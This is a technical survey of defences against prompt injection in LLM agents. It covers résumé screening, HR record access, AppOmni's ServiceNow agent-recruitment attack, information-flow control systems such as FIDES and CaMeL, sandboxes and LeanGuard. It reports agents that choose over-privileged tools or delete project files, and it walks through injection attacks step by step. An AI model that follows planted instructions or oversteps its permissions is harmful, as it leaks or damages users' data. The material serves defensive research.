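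*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* compares four designs, most of which limit the damage even if the model follows the planted text.

| Design | How it works | What an applicant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| All résumés together | One model reads every résumé and ranks them | Move up, or make the model mark down rivals |
| Similarity search | The model writes search queries, and software returns the résumés that match best | Move up by matching the wording of the job advertisement |
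| One model per résumé | An isolated model scores each résumé or fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and a separate step ranks the results | Get a false score or false values for their own résumé |
| Summary from a template | A model that never reads the résumés writes a summary with gaps, and isolated models supply the values | Put false values about themselves into the summary |

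Having one model read all the résumés together is the riskiest design because one applicant's text can change how the model judges everyone else. For example, a planted instruction could make the model ignore anyone who had worked for a particular company. When each résumé has its own model, an applicant can still push others down the list by inflating their own score, but can't alter the others' scores.

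Similarity search offers much less protection if a model then reads the best matches to summarise them. An applicant can copy phrases from the job advertisement to rank among those matches, and any instructions planted in the application then reach the model. The template design avoids this by letting the summarising model handle only named placeholders, such as one for a candidate's years of experience.

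Scoring each résumé separately also avoids order bias, which can occur without an attack. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. A model that sees only one résumé can't make this mistake, although the company still has to decide what score is good enough.

The most common trick is a hidden list of skills. None of the four designs prevents it, because the list is a false claim about the applicant's own qualifications. A detector can catch it by comparing the text that software extracts with the page a person sees. Zhang and colleagues built a second detector that does this with a model that reads both text and images. It took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.4 seconds and 0.01 cents for the rule-based detector. Neither detector can catch false claims in the résumé's visible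 text.

All these experiments measured rankings or shortlist decisions. Unlike a model that reads one résumé and has no tools, a recruitment agent that can open other applicants' files and send email could leak personal data, much as Zenity's replica of a customer-service inbox did.

### One staff record, several readers

An employee, a manager and a payroll officer may all ask an employee-service agent about the same record, but they may see different parts of it. Suppose that Priya works in the shop's warehouse and is on sick leave. The shop's rules could look like this:

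| Field in Priya's record | Priya | Her manager | Payroll officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of leave left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medical reason for absence | Yes | No | No |
| Notes on an open disciplinary investigation | No | Yes | No |

The record system has to check each field against the person asking. Row-level security isn't enough, because all three people are allowed to open Priya's row but none of them is allowed to see all five fields. An agent that can always fetch the whole record therefore has more access than any of the people it serves.

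A summary can erase these distinctions. Suppose an HR specialist who may see medical reasons asks the agent for an overview of long absences, and then shares it with managers. The record system can hide the medical field from managers, but it can't hide a mention of Priya's operation in the overview. This is another case of what Jiang and colleagues call permission laundering.

A shared memory can cause the same problem later. If the payroll officer asks about Priya's new bank account on Monday, the agent may save the answer in a memory it uses for everyone. When Priya's manager asks about her on Tuesday, the agent could repeat the account number from memory without querying the record system, which would have denied the request. Keeping a separate memory for each user would prevent this.

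When an agent uses a service account, the record system returns every field no matter who is asking, and the model has to filter out what that person shouldn't see. Some products let the company choose between this setup and one that uses each person's own access. Workato's *Agent Studio security* says that an agent's access to data depends either on the connection its builder set up or on the identity of the person using it.

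ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle IT and HR requests, offers a similar choice. According to its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026), an agent can run as a "dynamic user", with the roles (named sets of permissions) of the person asking, or as an "AI user", with fixed roles of its own. On the same page, ServiceNow warns customers not to confuse the list of people who may start an agent with the limits on what the agent can do. If every employee may start an agent that runs as an AI user with access to all pay records, only the model and its tools can prevent an employee from seeing everyone's pay.

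Running an HR agent with the permissions of the person asking is safer against a dishonest employee, but it doesn't stop planted instructions. The more access an honest user has, the more an attacker can do with a planted instruction, as researchers showed on ServiceNow.

### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI features, and its agents can pass work to one another. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described how text in a record could make a harmless agent recruit a more powerful one. Three default settings made this possible:

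- The language models available for Now Assist supported agent discovery, which lets one agent find another to help with a task.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents into the same team if a company deployed them to the same chat channel.
- It also marked each agent as discoverable when someone published it.

Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research on business software, tested these settings with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One categorised support tickets, while the other could read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use the channel where he deployed them. The attack worked like this:

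1. An ordinary user, who can create tickets but can't read other people's, files a ticket. Its description contains instructions to copy the text of a private ticket into this one, and to find another agent if necessary.
2. The administrator asks the categorising agent to process the new ticket.
3. The agent reads the description but has no tool for editing records. ServiceNow's software searches the team for a suitable agent and finds the one that manages records.
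4. The record agent runs with the administrator's permissions. It opens the private ticket and copies its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opens their own ticket and reads the private text.

As in the Supabase demonstration, the attacker's ticket was both the untrusted source and the sink. The categorising agent would have looked safe in a review of its own tools, because the ability to edit records came from another agent on its team. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

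ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello likewise told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. Each setting did what ServiceNow designed it to do, but the combination was risky, and AppOmni says users often didn't realise that ServiceNow had put their agents into one team. Administrators who know about the risk can switch off discovery for an individual agent.

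AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident. The test used IT tickets, not staff records, but an HR request can create the same vulnerability because an employee writes the text and someone with wider access asks an agent to process it. If that agent worked with another agent that could read disciplinary cases, the employee might get a colleague's case copied into their own request.

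AppOmni recommends separate teams, each containing only the agents needed for one task. This would have prevented the categorising agent from reaching the record agent. It also recommends human approval for tools that change records or send email.

In December 2025, ServiceNow added role masking as a required setting, according to Chen, a ServiceNow employee. It gives an agent only the roles that the user holds and the company has approved for the agent. If an HR administrator with roles for leave, pay and disciplinary cases uses an agent approved only for leave, the agent can open leave records but can't open pay records, even if it reads a planted instruction to do so. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* confirms that without this restriction the agent would inherit all the administrator's roles.

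Role masking could have stopped Costello's agents from creating a new administrator, if the company hadn't approved the role needed to do that. It might not have stopped the copying, because an agent that manages tickets needs to read and edit them. Role masking also doesn't apply to agents that run as AI users.

Any rule based on who is asking also fails if an attacker can pretend to be someone else. In October 2025, AppOmni reported a separate flaw to ServiceNow that allowed this. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that an attacker could, without logging in, impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and had updated most of the systems it hosts by the end of October.

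## Can data be tracked so that it never reaches the wrong tool?

Role masking and similar permissions limit which records an agent can open, but not where the contents go afterwards. Information-flow control restricts where they go. The harness labels each piece of data, keeps the label when the agent copies or combines the data, and checks it before running a sink. If the labels and rules are right, an attacker can't use planted text to bypass the check, because ordinary code makes the decision. The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks.

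### How labels combine

A label has two parts. Integrity records who could have written the data, in the simplest version as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality records who may see it, for example as a set of permitted readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use both parts. When a model or a program makes something new out of two inputs, the result gets the combination of their labels, written with the symbol ⊔:

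(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i is the integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and R is the set of readers. Since T ⊔ T = T and any combination that includes U gives U, the result is trusted only if both inputs are. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

Suppose that the shop labels customer 4471's order (T, {4471, shop}) and a help answer by another customer (U, everyone). If the support agent drafts an email from both, the draft's label is

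(T, {4471, shop}) ⊔ (U, everyone) = (U, {4471, shop}).

The draft keeps the order's restriction no matter how much the agent rewords the text, which prevents permission laundering. Before `send_email` runs, the harness checks that the address is trusted and that the recipient may read the message.

| Email | Label of the address | Who may read the message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date to customer 4471 | T, from her login | 4471 and the shop | Allow |
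| Order details to an address in a help answer | U | 4471 and the shop | Block, on both conditions |
| Help answer to customer 4471 | T, from her login | Everyone | Allow, even with a phishing link in it |
| Order details to her sister | T, typed by the customer | 4471 and the shop | Block, because the sister is not a permitted reader |

The shop could stop the phishing email by also requiring a trusted message, but then the agent could never email a help answer. Blocking the email to the sister protects the birthday surprise, but it also withholds the delivery date, which the customer wanted her sister to know. If the shop labelled each field of the order separately, the customer could release the date and keep the item and price private.

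The decision to send needs a label too, because planted text can trigger a call without supplying any of its arguments. A model bases that decision on its whole context, so the decision gets the combined label of everything the model has read. If the shop allows an email only when the decision to send it is trusted, one untrusted help answer in the context stops the agent from emailing even a delivery date.

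Costa and colleagues measured this effect by adding such checks to an ordinary agent on AgentDojo. In tests with no attack, the agent's task completion fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack workspace. A usable system therefore has to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES to track data and keep it from reaching the wrong tool. It extends the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a planner model calls tools without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

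In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner calls the email tool. The harness sees that the emails are less trusted than the planner's context, stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software forces the answer to be yes or no.
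3. The planner looks at that answer. A single yes or no has little room for planted instructions, so the company's rules can accept it as a basis for action.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes this variable to the calendar tool by name. The harness checks the labels and fills in the details.

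An attacker's email can still create a false meeting, but it can't make the agent forward the mailbox. The planner may also read a variable's full contents. Doing so makes its context untrusted, so the harness blocks later calls that require a trusted decision.

The next table gives the results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
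|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text stopped most attacks, and the checks stopped the rest. The zeros mean that no attack broke the rules the researchers had set. AgentDojo's scorer counted three successes against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and removed them. Across all the agents, they removed attacks that the harness had blocked, some that the rules allowed, such as Slack messages without links, and some that only altered a text. A company might still object to the last two kinds.

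With GPT-4o, the average share of tasks completed over the four settings fell from 84% to 50%, too large a drop to call modest, as Costa and colleagues do. Their description fits OpenAI's stronger o1 model better. With o1, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, though the checks were switched off for both.

FIDES guarantees that secret data doesn't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. If an agent contacted a debt collector only about customers with overdue bills, the contact alone would reveal the debt. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would effectively forbid any call with publicly visible effects once the agent has touched a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) later criticised this weaker guarantee on the grounds that leaks through the choice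 of calls can be made efficient.

They also treat the agent's replies to its user as harmless, although EchoLeak leaked data through one. The design allows for checks on replies, and Microsoft suggests treating a link to any unapproved site as a public channel. That rule would have missed EchoLeak, which sent the data through an approved site.

Several of the same researchers published a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe that the planner in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it often opens a variable unnecessarily and its next call is then blocked. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the rules and the label of its own context, and requires it to justify opening a variable. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

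Kolluri and colleagues also think earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control. An undefended agent completes more tasks if it can act freely, but many real products ask a person for approval before each consequential action. When the researchers made the undefended agent ask for approval too, it finished only 24.3% of the tasks without an interruption.

### CaMeL

FIDES plans one call at a time. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), plans the whole task before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a customer asks for the return instructions by email, the planner could write a program like this simplified one:

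```python
answer = search_help("return a lamp")
steps = quarantined_model("List the return steps", answer)
send_email(to=customer.email, body=steps)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles such a program:

1. The planner writes it in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
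3. The quarantined model turns untrusted text into values, such as `steps`. The planner never sees them.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and derived values keep the tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

A planted instruction in the help answer can change the text in `steps`, but it can't add a second email to the program. If the program branches on untrusted data, the planner has already written every branch. The remaining danger is a harmful value in a legitimate call, which the policies in step 5 have to handle.

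*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models and found that its protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent coordinates the work, a second reads the database and a third sends messages, and each runs CaMeL separately. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent doesn't follow the instruction, but it pastes the summary containing it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user and includes the email in the program it writes.

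Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction and a set of hidden variables. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks per model on each set-up. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate CaMeLs had crossed from one agent to another.

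The models behind these averages differed widely. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 doesn't need CaMeL, because the test used fixed attacks and adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model tested at scale. The experiment also had no policies switched on, so it tested the fixed program but not the tags.

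Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks. The average loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and multi-CaMeL lowered their completion by less than one additional point. Better models seem to be better at writing a program for data they can't see, but their loss is still substantial.

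### Simpler designs for narrower agents

An agent with a narrow job may not need labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The résumé-screening designs described earlier apply some of these six.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent gives up |
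|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Ask for any action on the list, if the attacker is the user | Using a result to choose the next step |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before any tool returns data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email | Changing the plan after a surprise |
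| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about one document | Free-text answers and comparisons between documents |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by its variable name | Falsify the hidden value | Decisions for which the planner must read the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values and influence branches | Steps that the program did not foresee |
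| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Replies that respond to the customer's exact words |

Context minimisation is the pattern aimed most directly at dishonest users. If a customer asks for the price of a car and adds instructions to grant a large discount, the model first turns the request into a database search. The harness then deletes the customer's message from the context, so the model writes the quote without those instructions.

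The paper recommends action selection and context minimisation for a customer-service chatbot, but finds that only the dual LLM pattern applies to a software engineering agent. This fits the earlier finding that coding agents are hard to restrict. More broadly, the paper argues that agents built on current language models are unlikely to be both general-purpose and reliably safe, so developers should ask which limited agents they can secure today.

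### Who decides the labels and rules?

Writing a good flow rule depends on knowing what could go wrong. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the rules from a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. When a user adds a private medical appointment, the agent moves a work meeting and tells the other attendee that the medical appointment is the reason.

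The developer first lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, such as privacy or prompt notice. The developer then works out which of the agent's actions could harm those values, and turns the important ones into rules that software can check. Here, one rule is that event details, and anything derived from them, must be kept from people who aren't attending. The other is that every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee.

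Doshi and colleagues then sort flows into four groups. The harness blocks some, such as private details going into an email. It requires others, such as the notification after a change. It allows safe ones without asking, and refers unclear ones to the user.

To apply these rules, the harness needs information about what each tool does and what its data contains. MCP servers can provide this only as optional hints, so Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels compulsory: the tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trustworthy. A server could also return "unsure", and the harness would then ask the user.

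They checked the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that violate a requirement. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a leak by email. With them, it found no leak within the limits of the search, and the modeled agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This supports the logic of the rules, but the check involved no real agent and assumed that the labels were correct.

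Correct labels are hard to get. The AgentDojo benchmark doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do the same because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. If the shop trusted everything from its own order system, it would label the courier's note as trusted, and the guarantee would fail even if the checking code worked correctly. Costa and colleagues also inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that others may have received it since.

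A malicious tool could label its own output as trusted. Doshi and colleagues think a company can rely on labels from its own tools, but would need trusted vendors or certification for other tools. Standard labels are at an early stage. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed as a draft a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI had co-written after running into gaps when they used MCP in production.

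FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL also assume that the user is trustworthy, but a shop can't safely assume this of its customers. If the shop labelled the customer's messages as untrusted, every decision based on them would be untrusted too, and the agent could do almost nothing for her. Reader labels would still help if the harness checked the agent's replies, because customer 4471 is not a permitted reader of order 1002, but they wouldn't stop her from lying to get a refund.

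### When labels spread to everything

Combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so in a long task more and more data gets labeled secret and untrusted. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish any of it.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how the arrangement of agents affects label creep. They generated random tasks, mostly with 20 tool calls each, and divided the calls among 5 to 20 agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and an agent that received labelled data kept the label permanently. They measured loss as the share of calls that agents made in a sensitive state.

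Labels spread less when agents could talk to each other directly, because messages that pass through an intermediary leave their labels there. With four sensitive calls, the loss was about five percentage points higher with a central coordinator than with direct links. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. However, letting every agent talk directly to every other creates many more links to monitor.

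Much of the spread remained even with ideal links. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a good arrangement can reduce label creep, but that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation's percentages don't predict how many tasks would fail, because it involved no language models and a real company would not block every call made in a sensitive state.

One way to remove labels is to estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) does this for each tool call. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with an error rate of 3.9% per run. That trade-off may be worthwhile in everyday use, but it makes the protection probable rather than guaranteed, and an attacker could look for wordings that the estimate misses.

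PRUDENTIA can instead prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, that one approval removes the protection from everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent for secret data, because whether it is all right to share depends too much on the situation.

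### False data without an instruction

Like a poisoned memory, an invoice can do harm without containing any instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains the attacker's account number. A fixed plan doesn't help, because the user did ask the agent to pay the invoice.

An integrity rule that requires a trusted account number does help. SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, plans each request in advance and keeps labels on saved results, so Tuesday's payment would still be marked as depending on untrusted data. SPA also hides the saved contents from the planner, so instructions planted in the invoice couldn't change Tuesday's plan. But the integrity rule also blocks payment of an honest invoice, because that account number came from outside too.

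On AgentDojo, switching on SPA's label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The harness rejected about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. The attack success rate fell from 0.4% to 0.0%, a difference of four attacks out of 949, since planning in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks. However, the benchmark's attacks mainly plant instructions, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that supply false account numbers, where the checks matter most.

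Girrens and Wang suggest setting requirements for individual tool arguments and trusting a value once a specific check has confirmed it. For example, a company could check an account number against its list of known suppliers. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) shows why the details of such requirements matter, using a CaMeL policy that requires a payment's recipient to come from the user's original request. The policy can block a legitimate payment to someone named elsewhere, and planted text could still raise the amount.

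No label can show that data is true. If a hospital trusted the referring clinic, it would label the clinic's letter as trusted, and the wrong methotrexate dose in the letter would pass every label check.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Sometimes an agent can't know its next step until it has read something untrusted. An agent repairing a failing program, for example, can't plan every step at the start, because each change may produce a different error. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the sequence of tool calls depended on the data in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% of banking and Slack tasks.

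Defences perform worse on benchmarks with more tasks of this kind. *AgentDyn* (2026), which includes changing tasks and helpful instructions from outside sources, reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older tests struggled substantially. A defence that ignores all outside instructions fails when the user needs the agent to follow legitimate instructions from a website.

Designers have tried to make plans more flexible without letting untrusted text rewrite them:

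- FIDES lets the planner see a yes-or-no answer, or a choice from a short list of tasks. This works if the developer can foresee the options.
- CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program against rules before running it, for example that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If the program breaks a rule, the planner gets an explanation and tries again. This repairs a bad plan, but only before the agent has learned anything from its tools.
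- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a second agent read untrusted text and still call tools, as long as its labels permit each call. It can react to what it reads, but only with actions that the company would accept from an untrusted source.

A planner can also write branches for everything that might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo's, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. An attacker can also exploit the extra branches by changing what appears on the screen to push the agent into a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation, and every call on that branch is part of the approved plan.

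## What do narrower permissions, policy checks and human approval prevent?

Information-flow control tracks data as an agent works. Other controls restrict the agent's tool calls, wherever the data came from. A company can give the agent fewer permissions, check each call against a written policy, or ask a person to approve it.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege limits a program to the access its current job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies this at several levels, including which tools the model can see, which values it can put in a call, how much data a tool returns, and how much authority one agent can pass to another. The next table shows what common restrictions remove from a harmful chain.

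| Restriction | What it removes | What permitted calls can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools and credentials | Sinks that change records | Leak what the agent reads, through another tool or its reply |
| Access to one customer, project or repository | Private sources outside it | Leak or damage the data inside it |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Anything the credential allows until then |
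| A list of approved network destinations | Direct transfers to an attacker's server | Send data out through an approved site |
| A sandbox around files | Changes to files outside it | Delete or alter files inside it, including code that the developer later runs |

In the Cline case, a token that expired within an hour would have been useless by the time someone published the altered version. The token that the PocketOS agent found might also have been useless if it had been short-lived.

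The permissions an agent needs change from task to task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs only read access to one repository to summarise its open issues, but needs write access for its next task, fixing a failing build. Offering the agent both a narrow and a broad tool isn't enough, because it may choose the broad one unnecessarily. In a 544-scenario test that the paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The harness therefore has to withhold the broad tool until a task needs it.

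*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether a small language model can choose an agent's permissions. Before the agent starts, the model uses the task description to predict which of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders, the agent will need. Compared with granting every permission, limits based on the employee's department reduced exposure by 27.9%, and adding the task predictions increased the reduction to 84.4%. The exposure measure counts a high-risk permission three times as heavily as a low-risk one.

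However, the prediction also withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, more than twice the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance. The 84.4% includes these wrongly withheld permissions. The tasks came from an invented company. Planted text in a task description could also lead the model to grant more permissions than the task needed.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code's sandbox, where shell commands can write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved sites. Anthropic says both limits are necessary because a command that could reach any site could send out private files, and one that could change any file could tamper with the system to gain network access. In the company's own use, the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%.

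The web version of Claude Code also keeps the developer's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, so an attacker who controls the agent can't steal them from it. When the agent tries to upload code, separate software checks the destination and the branch, then adds the real credential.

The sandbox's default settings on a developer's own computer leave gaps. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer unless the developer restricts them, so preventing a leak depends mostly on the list of approved sites. Approving a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak, because the software that enforces the list doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. The sandbox covers only shell commands, while built-in file tools and MCP tools rely on separate permission rules.

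Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them. In 41 reports, the sandbox suited the work poorly. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and repeated requests to rerun a command without protection led users to switch the sandbox off. Agents could still delete project files inside the sandbox. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could repair the harm, 40% described at least some permanent loss.

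YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less. Undoing a change can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS also restricts which files an agent may open.

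### How LeanGuard checks a call

Permissions determine whether an agent has an exchange tool, but not whether it may exchange a particular order now. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a system that decides this for every proposed call. The company writes its policy in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. LeanGuard then works as follows:

1. The model proposes an ordinary tool call, and the harness holds it back.
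2. LeanGuard reads the relevant facts from the company's own database. It also reads a journal of earlier calls and confirmations, which the model can't edit.
3. It checks the call against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the call, LeanGuard records it in the journal before the tool runs. An agent that gets no reply therefore can't repeat a refund by trying again.
5. If the policy forbids the call, the agent can receive the name of the broken rule and a hint about how to satisfy it.

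The rule for allowing a call is:

allow = (at least one permit holds) AND (every requirement holds) AND (no prohibition applies) AND (no evaluation error occurs)

A permit names a class of actions that the agent may take, and LeanGuard denies any action without one. A requirement adds a condition that even a broad permit can't override. LeanGuard also handles missing or malformed data. Suppose a rule requires that an order not be cancelled, and the database returns no status. A carelessly written program might treat the order as not cancelled, but LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

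In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item. An attacker has planted text in a tool's output that says she has already approved and tells the agent to settle the price difference through the attacker's gift card. The agent proposes that exchange, but LeanGuard denies it. The agent then asks the customer and proposes a corrected call.

| Condition | Where LeanGuard looks | First call | Corrected call |
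|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the exchange tool | Policy | Yes | Yes |
| The order belongs to the signed-in customer | Order database | Yes | Yes |
| The payment method is on her account | Customer record | No | Yes |
| She confirmed this exact exchange | Journal | No | Yes |
| Decision | | Deny | Allow |

The planted claim of approval has no effect because LeanGuard doesn't accept text from tool outputs as evidence. The customer has to confirm the exchange on a screen that the model doesn't control. Her confirmation works once, and only for that order, item and payment method.

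Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call only if the written policy does, but not that the policy itself is correct. A language model drafted the rules from the company's instructions and people corrected them by hand, so mistakes may remain. The guarantee also assumes that the database is accurate and that the agent cannot bypass the check.

### What LeanGuard stopped, and what it cost

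The team tested LeanGuard on DTap, a platform for running attacks on agents in simulated workplaces. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data, but had no authority to change anything. The figures are averages over five models.

| Setting | Direct attack success | Indirect attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% | 75.1% → 75.3% |
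| Customer service | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% | 71.1% → 29.0% |
| Travel | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% | 66.6% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% | 45.9% → 0.3% |
| Files | Not tested | 5.3% → 0.0% | 22.2% → 3.0% |
| All seven settings | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

The last row also includes finance and legal work. Telecom kept its performance because its ordinary tasks rarely change records, while booking a trip always does. In the medical setting, LeanGuard blocked registering patients, so nearly every later step failed. Even with the medical tasks excluded, completion fell sharply, from 60.2% to 24.3%.

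These results mostly measure the effect of removing write access, and read-only credentials alone might have achieved much the same. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up overstates the protection a company would get if it allowed legitimate changes.

In 289 cases, an attack succeeded even though LeanGuard had allowed no tool call that changed a record. A check on tool calls can't prevent such attacks because the harm is in what the agent writes, such as a wrong bill amount, a false claim about company policy or a manipulated diagnosis.

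The second test used tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, and let the agents change orders and bookings. Without LeanGuard, agents made forbidden changes in at least 28 of 1,390 conversations (2.0%). With LeanGuard they made none, which follows from its design. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its denials, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 68.9% when it didn't. The overall figure combines a loss of 7.9 percentage points in retail with small gains in the airline and telecom tasks.

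Tau²-bench has no attackers, and the agents on DTap could not change records, so neither test covers the shop's situation, where an agent must issue legitimate refunds while someone tries to obtain false ones. The retail example suggests that LeanGuard would help there, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

All five models belong to the Qwen family and are small by current standards, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. LeanGuard's guarantee applies whichever model is used, because ordinary code makes the decision, but the percentages vary by model. Without protection, direct attacks succeeded in 46.7% of cases against the smallest model, 74.4% against the one with 9 billion parameters, and 40.3% against the largest and newest. This variation gives little basis for predicting the results of a leading commercial model.

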